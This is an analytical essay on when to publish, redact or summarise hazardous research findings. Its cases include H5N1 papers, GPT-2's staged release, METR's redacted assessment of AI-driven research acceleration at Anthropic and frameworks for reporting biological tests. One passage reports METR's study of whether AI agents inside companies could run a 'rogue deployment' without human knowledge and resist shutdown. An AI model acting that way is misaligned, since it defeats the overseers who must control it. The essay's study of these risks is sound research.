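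At the end of March the board reversed itself. Michael Imperiale, another member, told NPR that officials had ruled out a system for sharing with only some people, which left publishing in full or not at all. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some corrections.

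The majority also cited the authors' clarified results, which no longer seemed to show that the mutations produced a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They thought the data might help health officials monitor the virus, and that withholding the data could damage international cooperation on flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the research. They also doubted that defenders could soon use it, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread.

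The two sides disagreed about both factors from the worked example. The majority expected publication to speed up pandemic preparation and add little to the risk of attack, and the minority expected the opposite.

It is hard to say what changed the board's mind. Berns stressed that redaction was unworkable, while the board's written findings put more weight on the new scientific information. In a leaked letter described in CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012), Michael Osterholm, one of the six, accused officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to get a reversal. All three explanations could be partly true. The vote is therefore only weak evidence that full publication was better than restricted sharing, which was not on offer. The board urged the government to build a system for controlled access before the next such paper arrived. It also said that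 Fouchier should leave out any additional information that would let someone make a virus both highly lethal and airborne.

The journals published the two papers in May and June 2012. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how the US government then began reviewing risky projects before funding them. Under a 2013 framework, the health department could fund this kind of H5N1 experiment only if it expected the researchers to share the results broadly, so officials could avoid paying for results that were too risky to publish.

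### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released two larger versions in May and August, and the largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the delay gave OpenAI time to study the risks and other people time to adapt. OpenAI also arranged for four outside organisations to study the models, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface.

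During those nine months OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought media coverage of its own announcement had prompted the discussion, which would make GPT-2 a minor example of an attention hazard.

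OpenAI's monitoring revealed much less about skilled attackers. OpenAI acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminal groups are hard to observe, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The reassuring result therefore applies mainly to amateurs who discuss their plans in public. It is also hard to tell whether delaying the release prevented misuse, because OpenAI would have seen the same lack of misuse if GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

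Research by its partners suggests that the delay withheld only a modest improvement. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University selected the most readable fake news articles from three versions of the model and asked people to judge them. Participants found articles from the version released in May credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger versions around 75% of the time, about the same as real New York Times articles. Someone who picked out the best results could already have produced fairly convincing fakes in May.

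The closest thing to a fix was software for detecting machine-written text. OpenAI's detector was about 95% accurate on text from the largest model, in tests where half the samples were human. On a website where few posts are machine-written, a detector that accurate could still raise mostly false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 posts were machine-written, and the detector were right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would correctly flag 95 machine-written posts but also flag 495 written by people. Attackers can also adapt. The University of Washington researchers who built a similar model, Grover, found that when they filtered its articles through a detector, those that got through were harder to detect afterwards.

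Critics of the delay used two nearly opposite arguments, and Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, made both. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, he first said that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he said that the dangers were a reason for openness, because researchers needed the tools to guard against misuse. For a similar reason, Rowan Zellers and his colleagues had designed Grover to write fake news, and they reported that Grover itself was the best detector of its articles. OpenAI's results weaken this argument. Its detector built from RoBERTa, a model not designed to generate text, outperformed one built from a version of GPT-2 of equivalent capacity, so defenders did not necessarily need the generator.

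A stronger criticism was that the delay could not stop a determined attacker. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show how easily others could do it. Gokaslan also objected that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. By November OpenAI accepted that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because it had already described the model and released smaller versions.

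The students' work is good evidence that a government could have built GPT-2 without OpenAI's help. It is much weaker evidence about a spammer who could run a downloaded model but not train one, which puts him in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. Gokaslan and Cohen also gave him a model he could run when they published their version. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

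OpenAI could not take back any version of GPT-2 once people had downloaded it, but developers who host a model themselves can withdraw access or add safeguards if they see misuse. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022, intending to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A staged release depends on security as well as monitoring, because a leak can end the early stages before anyone has learned much from them.

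Some developers now also give early access to users who can use the extra time to prepare defenses. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few partners in April 2026, it gave them a chance to find and repair software flaws before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI could make less use of its delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model in 2019, because no software patch could stop people from believing a plausible machine-written article.

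## What is lost when evidence is withheld?

When a developer withholds a finding to keep it from attackers, the people who might check the developer's judgement cannot see it either. Some developers try to compensate by showing the evidence to an outside evaluator, which then publishes its conclusions. This gives readers a second opinion, but they still cannot see the evidence for either one.

### The case for publishing evidence

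In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued that outside evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. Cotra, who works at the nonprofit METR but was giving her own views, was writing about loss-of-control risk, the danger that AI systems will escape human control. She thinks the science of this risk is too young for talk of auditing companies, because most of their safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. She would rather see evaluators investigate open questions and publish what they find, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

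When evidence is withheld, companies learn less from each other. Competitors find it hard, socially and legally, to exchange details in private, so their researchers read one another's papers, system cards and risk reports for ideas about practical problems such as monitoring a model. These documents rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy a method and test it on its own systems. Cotra thinks the industry needs this detail before it can agree on safety standards.

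Publication also lets scientists outside AI companies take part. At present they know too little about what happens inside the companies to contribute much. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they gain much less than company employees from faster progress, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed.

When an evaluator publishes its verdict without the evidence, outsiders can't easily tell whether it investigated well. A company therefore gains more from choosing a lenient evaluator than it would if the evaluator had to show its evidence and methods.

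Cotra accepts that no investigation will be fully open. Evaluators have limited time, companies will insist on redactions to protect intellectual property, and readers will still have to trust that evaluators are not lying. METR's own report on an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, included a methods appendix but left out the prompts and code. Cotra still thought that a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

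Her argument seems strongest for evidence about how companies run and supervise their own models. It is harder to apply to tests of whether a model can help with a biological weapon, because a description detailed enough for another company to copy may also be detailed enough for an attacker. She names commercial and practical limits, and misuse adds another. But an evaluator who withholds a dangerous protocol can often still publish the number of participants, the baseline and the range of results, which give an outside scientist much of what they need to judge the work.

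### Good excuses for hiding bad news

A developer may also withhold evidence because it is embarrassing. A bad safety result can reduce sales, delay a release or lead to regulation, and the developer usually decides whether to disclose it.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that if sellers can prove the quality of their goods, buyers will take silence as a sign of poor quality, so all but the worst sellers have a reason to disclose it. The argument fails when some sellers have a reason other than poor quality to stay silent.

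When disclosure is hazardous for some developers, others can use that hazard as a pretext for hiding alarming results. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have an alarming result and hide it, while the other 80 have reassuring results. If all 80 publish, readers know that every silent developer is hiding something. But if 24 of the 80 also stay silent because their test methods would help an attacker, only 20 of the 44 silent developers, or about 45%, have an alarming result. Those 20 can give the same explanation as the other 24, and readers cannot tell them apart.

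Selective publication of drug trials has shown how misleading it can be to withhold evidence. In a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the US drug regulator's records of 74 antidepressant trials with the results published in medical journals. The regulator had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the regulator's figure was 51%. Turner could count the missing trials because the regulator had a list of them, but outsiders have no such list of the tests that AI developers run.

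In 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that cigarette companies had spent decades denying dangers of smoking that they knew about. Four years earlier, tobacco companies had defeated a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand, by arguing that their recipes were trade secrets. The recipes probably were valuable to competitors, but keeping them secret also kept smokers from learning what was in their cigarettes.

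Both comparisons are imperfect. Publishing a failed antidepressant trial does not help anyone build a weapon, so AI developers sometimes have a better reason for secrecy than drug companies did. AI developers also sometimes publish bad news voluntarily. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of its own risks for revealing alarming facts that the company did not have to disclose. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to report them all. His praise depended on Anthropic not having silently omitted the worst, which he could not check.

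### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows what readers lose even when an independent evaluator has seen the evidence. METR was studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors could develop dangerous capabilities before governments, or its own safety staff, are ready.

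Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

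Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI built by combining many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

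Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the causes add up, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, and at twice the old rate with it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but much less sure how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from other factors, such as hiring. Anthropic's staff did not agree on this either.

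The published scores alone corrected one mistaken impression. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with its Mythos model and then continued at the old pace. He thought the scores for unreleased models made that argument untenable. Those scores also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

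### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, while METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether it mattered.

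METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss consisted of key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

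Readers can examine the claim that progress has roughly doubled because they have the benchmark analysis, but they have much less evidence for judging the claim that AI caused most of the change. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted version, noted that METR's reasons for that conclusion were redacted. Mowshowitz wrote that the analysis of bottlenecks was also redacted, although one of the study's most alarming conclusions was that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

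Cotra's own calculations show how much depends on the missing reasons. She reasoned that better methods are only one source of progress, alongside greater computing power, so doubling overall progress through better methods alone would require those methods to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers' labour is in turn only one input to better methods, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter about equally, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in progress on methods:

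required increase in labour = (2 to 3)² = 4 to 9 times

Cotra then raised her estimate to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times faster, a figure METR treated as very loose evidence. Anyone can repeat Cotra's arithmetic or dispute the squaring step. But the calculation is based on the premise that AI caused the doubling, and if AI caused only half of the increase, the answer would be much lower. Outsiders cannot see most of the evidence that would settle how much of the increase AI caused.

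According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Redacting it therefore loses more, because other scientists might have interpreted it differently. If the evidence had been clear, an honest evaluator's summary might have been nearly as good as the original. Cotra expects outsiders to contribute most when the evidence is ambiguous.

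METR published several facts that help readers judge METR itself. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR reached any conclusion. Readers know that this check is missing only because METR told them, much as Turner knew about the missing drug trials only because the regulator had kept a list.

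### Reports with fewer redactions

In May, METR had published a broader study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, with very few important redactions. The study examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the report.

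Much of the difference is probably due to what each study is about. Researchers can report on whether agents might misbehave without revealing how to build a better model, but they can hardly explain why research is speeding up without doing so.

The May statement is also only partly reassuring. METR mentioned only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admitted that the companies had removed interesting supporting details without any note in the text. It had objected to relatively few redactions, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. A company could also have left the study without public notice before approving the use of any of its information, so the public cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

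METR's other reviews of Anthropic suggest that the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, because evidence left out of a document doesn't need to be redacted. When METR reviewed the company's February 2026 account of the risks from automated research, it had no specific redactions to comment on. Yet METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and only summarised the results.

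In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) also reported no redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report, but it contained examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

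| METR publication | What METR worked from | What the companies redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February account of automated research | Anthropic's report and some non-public evidence from other projects | Nothing specific for METR to comment on |
| May report on four companies | Internal models and non-public information from each company | Nothing else important, except where noted |
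| October review of misalignment risk | Anthropic's internal risk report | Nothing |
| November assessment of research speed | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The most heavily redacted of the four publications followed one of METR's closest looks at a company's research, though four are too few to establish a pattern. This would make sense, since an evaluator who has seen little confidential information has little to redact. A heavily redacted assessment may therefore rest on better evidence than one with no redactions, even though readers can check less of it.

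### Two versions of the August risk report

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. In its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had less confidence in this judgement than before, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further improvement.

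The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

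The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate, and Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high gives the public sentence some support. But a reader could not have told from it whether Anthropic's figure was 1.3 or 1.97, or that the company thought it might already have passed two. Two matters because, as Cotra explains, Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The company reaches it when its models improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason.

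METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it might be about to meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thought it already had.

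It is hard to see how the words "just below two, and possibly above" could have helped an attacker, and a competitor would not have learned much from them either. Of all the information discussed here, this was probably the least risky to disclose, and disclosing it would have alerted governments almost three months earlier.

### The case for not helping other developers

Anthropic told METR that its redactions to METR's November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A month earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had said that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could be useful to malicious actors and some, such as information about compute or training, was commercially sensitive. The explanation for the November redactions fits the second reason, and Anthropic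 did not say that they were meant to prevent misuse.

In Bostrom's terms this is a competitiveness hazard, which ordinarily harms only the company that loses its lead. The best argument for Anthropic's position is that the harm here would extend beyond the company. If AI systems that improve other AI systems are dangerous, then knowledge of how to speed up that process is dangerous too, even if the rival that gains it means no harm. A competitor could use a list of bottlenecks to decide where to invest, and estimates of algorithmic progress to see which lines of research pay off. Every developer, including those with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's, might then reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Anyone who wants the industry to slow down therefore has some reason to support such redactions.

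The argument for redaction fits some details better than others. Rivals can already learn from METR's main finding, which Anthropic allowed it to publish, that AI can greatly speed up research, and that may be the most encouraging thing they could learn. The redactions can therefore protect only the knowledge of how to do it, which plausibly includes methods and bottlenecks. METR never got to check how Anthropic divides computing power between safety and capabilities. Competitors would probably learn less from that split about how to go faster than the public would learn about Anthropic's priorities, though the company considers compute information commercially sensitive.

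A larger difficulty is that Anthropic's explanation is weak evidence of its motive, because the company would want to keep its methods from competitors even if faster research posed no danger. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Both reasons may well be true. Brinsa observes that METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

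Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of having the study at all. If Anthropic had insisted on complete secrecy, or METR on complete openness, the public might have learned nothing. He also thought the US Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the full version, since legislators do not compete with the company.

### The request from Parliament

The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR safety report without issuing a subpoena. On 27 November, its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, requesting the full document by 4 December or an explanation of each redaction, according to Hamza Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

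White (2026) replied on the day of the deadline that Anthropic could provide neither the unredacted report nor the missing information, because the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. She gave this one reason for all the redactions. She said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and she accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work, calling this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

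Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He wrote that his committee had a duty to scrutinise AI developers and needed evidence to judge the risks to the country. He added that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

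Byrne's second request is a harder test of Anthropic's explanation than his first. A committee of legislators does not build AI models, so the information could speed up other developers only if somebody leaked it. That risk is real, because politicians and their staff may be worse at keeping secrets than a small team of evaluators inside the company, and one leak could undo all the redactions. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting a few members or expert advisers read the document without keeping a copy. If the company refused even that, commercial caution would become a more likely explanation than concern about an industry-wide race.

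White's letter also gives lawmakers a reason to want the evidence. She pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed principles for AI legislation that included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. To write such a law, Parliament would need to know how to measure that speed and how much of it comes from AI. The evidence Anthropic withheld includes METR's intermediate measures and reasons for attributing most of that speed to AI.

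## What should be published, redacted or summarised?

When reporting a test, a developer can usually publish each finding in full, redact the dangerous parts or give a summary. For biological tests, the Frontier Model Forum has sorted the possible contents of a report by who may see them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what a model report must contain for outsiders to be able to judge its tests.

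### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum makes Tier 1 information public. Tier 2 information goes only to trusted networks, which include government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key vendors. Tier 3 information stays with those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create an information or attention hazard.

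| Item | Tier | Reason for the placement |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | 1 | Shows the scope of the test without sensitive details |
| Scientific domain | 1 | Gives context, and a broad label such as "virology" reveals little |
| General method | 1 | Lets outside experts assess the results |
| Methods and results for public benchmarks | 1 | Public tests benefit from public discussion |
| Participants' backgrounds | 1 | Readers need them to judge validity and bias |
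| Models tested* | 1 | Other researchers can repeat or extend the test |
| Sample tasks* | 1 | Make the results tangible and help other evaluators |
| Method of analysis* | 1 | Lets scientists judge the numbers and build on them |
| Main findings* | 1 | Support trust in the developer's safety claims |
| Limitations | 1 | Keep readers from misinterpreting the findings |
| Full threat model* | 2 | Experts need to discuss it, but wider disclosure is risky |
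| Detailed method | 2 | May include hazardous data or a company's own tests |
| Detailed results and interpretation* | 2 | Expert feedback improves testing, but specific results may be hazardous |
| Elicitation methods* | 2 | Help others reproduce a result, but may help attackers misuse a model |
| Specific weaknesses of a model* | 3 | Show how to exploit a particular model |
| Training data that raises biology scores | 3 | Could aid misuse, help competitors and attract attention |
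| Private test datasets | 3 | Only a few organisations need them to make decisions |

Asterisks mark items whose tier may depend on the result. A method of analysis is normally public, but details that specify a dangerous ability move to Tier 2. If the results point to a weakness that attackers could exploit, the developer should fix it before publishing anything about it. Conversely, a warning that some model can be exploited may go to trusted networks if it names neither the model nor the method.

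The main findings include the model's accuracy, its general risk level with and without safeguards, and the human score for comparison. The Forum thinks publishing these is unlikely to add risk. A developer using its own benchmark should also publish one sample question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. This is a fairly generous minimum for public disclosure, and some of the model reports described earlier fall well short of it.

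The boundaries are less clear at the restrictive end. The Forum says trusted networks may see custom-built benchmarks, but it puts private datasets in Tier 3. It then allows evaluators to share some of those datasets through trusted networks. A developer could probably justify either tier for the same set of questions. The Forum also gives little reason for keeping private datasets from other experts.

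Elicitation methods are in Tier 2 partly because of the experts' disagreement described earlier. A precautionary scheme restricts information when experts disagree, so the placement does not show that most of them thought publication was dangerous. The Forum's compromise of publishing the hours spent on elicitation or a general principle doesn't give readers much information. For example, a team could spend 500 hours on prompts that barely improve the model's performance.

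### STREAM's 28 criteria

McCaslin and her co-authors came mostly from research organisations that read or run these tests, including METR, GovAI and SecureBio. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their standard, STREAM, covers chemical and biological benchmarks, and its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What a developer has to report |
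|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What the test measures, which scores would matter, and a sample question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | Number and type of questions, who wrote the answers, and who or what graded them |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, and efforts to get the best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores, uncertainty, and results under different conditions |
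| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the same test, or another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, how, and who disagreed |

Some criteria are alternatives. Three apply only when people grade the answers, for instance, and three others only when a model does.

On each criterion, a report gets 0 points if it falls short of the minimum requirement, 0.5 if it meets the minimum, and 1 if it also supplies all or most of what is required for full credit. For example, a report earns 0.5 points on uncertainty for giving a confidence interval with its scores, and 1 point for also stating how many times the developer ran the test. Graders score each test separately, except on the interpretation criteria, which they may apply once to the whole report. They ignore anything published elsewhere, because readers should not have to search several documents for the evidence.

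McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it satisfies every criterion. Their standard measures only whether readers have enough information to notice flaws in the tests. Even a perfect score would not show that a model is safe or that its tests were good, because a developer could run a badly flawed test, describe it fully and still get a perfect score.

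A developer must publish one question and one answer from each test to get any credit for the sample question, but it may redact the sensitive parts. McCaslin's team illustrate this with an invented question about modifying a pathogen. They hide the pathogen, the trait and the genetic changes, but keep the list of points the answer must cover. They also replace most of the sample answer with labels that describe what is missing, such as four protocol steps of roughly 600 words. They include a note that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty.

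A reader of this redacted example can see that the test requires long technical answers, which are much harder to guess than multiple-choice ones, and that the question is about as hard as most of the others. But redaction removes most of the evidence about the test's accuracy, so the reader cannot tell whether the answer would work in a laboratory or whether the grader was right to give it a high mark.

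Developers lose no marks for leaving out sensitive details if they confirm in the report that they gave those details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party provides an attestation. Without this rule, a developer could raise its score by publishing something dangerous. But the rule makes scores harder to compare, because a developer that shows its elicitation method only to an institute could get the same full marks as one that publishes it, even though the public can examine only the published method.

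### Where the two schemes conflict

The Forum and McCaslin's team agree about many basic facts, such as the type of test, the models tested and the human baseline. They disagree more about how the developer obtained and interpreted its results.

| Information | Frontier Model Forum | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Details for trusted networks only | Methods in high detail for full marks, with sample prompts if possible |
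| Interpretation | Risk level in public, detailed reasoning for trusted networks | The weight given to each test, what would have changed the conclusion, forecasts and disagreements |
| Threat model | Full version for trusted networks | Type of attacker, type of weapon, and the AI abilities that would help |
| Studies of human uplift | Detailed methods for trusted networks, or private | As much about the tasks as is feasible and advisable |

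A developer that followed the Forum's compromise on elicitation and published only that it had spent 300 hours on the work and given the model tools would score zero on STREAM's criterion for elicitation methods. Even half a point requires describing the prompts and how the developer sampled the model's answers. The developer could satisfy both schemes by publishing an outline of its methods and obtaining an attestation about the rest.

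McCaslin and colleagues cite 2023 research which found that a single technique, such as giving a model tools or having it reason step by step, could raise its benchmark scores to rival those of a significantly larger model. This is a reason to publish the techniques a developer tried, since readers cannot interpret a low score without knowing them, but also a reason for secrecy, since an attacker might gain a lot from an effective technique. The argument for secrecy seems weak for techniques that every experienced user knows, such as web search. It is much stronger for a new technique, or for a dataset that makes a model better at biology.

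The Forum's restriction on disclosing interpretation looks too broad. STREAM requires a developer to report how long its staff had to consider the results before release, whether it had decided in advance which results would change its conclusion, and whether anyone notable disagreed. An attacker could probably use none of this. A forecast that the next model will cross a threshold is more sensitive, since an attacker may decide to wait for that model, but it also gives governments time to prepare. The public needs to see the developer's reasoning because commercial pressure could easily influence it. Two companies whose models get the same score might assign different risk levels, and a reader who sees only the levels would not know why.

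The conflict over threat models is smaller than it looks, because STREAM requires only a few sentences about who the attacker is and what help they need, while the Forum worries about a fully detailed account of an attack.

Each scheme suits the interests of the people who wrote it. The Forum's members are developers, who would have commercial reasons for secrecy even if nobody wanted to misuse their models, and several of STREAM's authors assess developers' claims for a living. These interests are a reason to ask what specific hazard a redaction would prevent before accepting it, though they don't make either group wrong.

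### Totals, ranges and risk levels

A developer that considers individual results too sensitive to publish can combine them into one score, but this can hide a model's strength on a particular topic. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 20 on each of five topics. One model answers 12 questions correctly on every topic. Another answers all 20 correctly on one topic and 10 on each of the other four. Both score 60% overall. If experts score 70% on every topic, both models look weaker than experts, even though the second beats them on one topic. That could matter a great deal if the topic covers the step at which most would-be attackers fail.

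For the uneven model, the developer could publish any of the following:

| What the developer publishes | What a reader can check | What an attacker might learn |
|---|---|---|
| A risk level, such as "medium" | Whether the developer took the precautions it had promised for that level | Roughly how capable the model is |
| A range, such as 55% to 65% | Whether the score is below the experts' 70% | Little more |
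| The total, 60% | How much the score has changed since the last model | Little more |
| A score for each topic | Whether the total hides a dangerous strength | Which topic to ask the model about |
| Every question and answer | Whether the questions are sound and the grading is fair | Possibly the answers themselves |

Publishing a model's score as a range is useful only if the score readers need to compare it with falls outside that range. If experts had scored 62%, a reader who saw that the model scored "55% to 65%" could not tell whether it did better or worse than the experts. A risk level is even harder to check, unless the developer has published the rule for converting scores into levels.

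The breakdown by topic gives both readers and attackers the most new information for its length. An attacker could also learn from it which parts of the work the model does badly, and so where they would need human help. A developer could label the topics A to E, so that readers would see the uneven performance without learning which topic caused it. This would hide the topics only partly, because someone with access to the model could ask it about each likely topic and see where it did best.

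Topic scores are also less precise than the overall score. A score of 50% on 20 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points, compared with about 10 points for a score of 60% on all 100 questions. Modest differences between topics may therefore be due to chance, and a developer that publishes topic scores should give the number of questions in each topic.

Published totals can accidentally reveal a breakdown. Suppose a developer reports 60 correct answers out of 100, later removes one topic from the test, and reports 40 out of 80 for the same model. Anyone can subtract to find that the model answered all 20 removed questions correctly. A developer therefore needs to check new figures against everything it has already published.

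Averaging over repeated attempts can also hide a danger. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% on its best run. In another, human experts average 62%. If both examples described the same test, reporting only the average would place the model well below the experts, even though it could sometimes beat them. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and maximum to usually be the most informative figures, since a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm.

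*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace a combined score back to the evidence for it. Each score sits on a path with up to five levels: a family of related tests, a collection that combines several tests, the individual test, a part of that test, and the scoring rule. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH leads to its accuracy on the advanced part of one version, MATH-500. A developer could use the same structure to show where it had withheld something, for instance by publishing the scores for a family and for each test, and marking the parts of one test as withheld.

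Reuel and colleagues also examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the publisher left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. These findings cover AI testing in general, and most of the missing settings could hardly help anyone build a weapon. Developers clearly omit a lot for reasons other than safety, perhaps including haste, so readers should not assume that a gap in a biology report is a careful redaction.

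### Private test questions

Developers have a good reason to keep even harmless test questions private. Much of the text that models are trained on comes from the internet, so if someone publishes a test with its answers, the next model may learn them in training, and its score will then partly measure memory. Scale Labs reported that non-experts using AI did better than trained experts on several biology benchmarks, which would be much less worrying if the models had memorised the answers.

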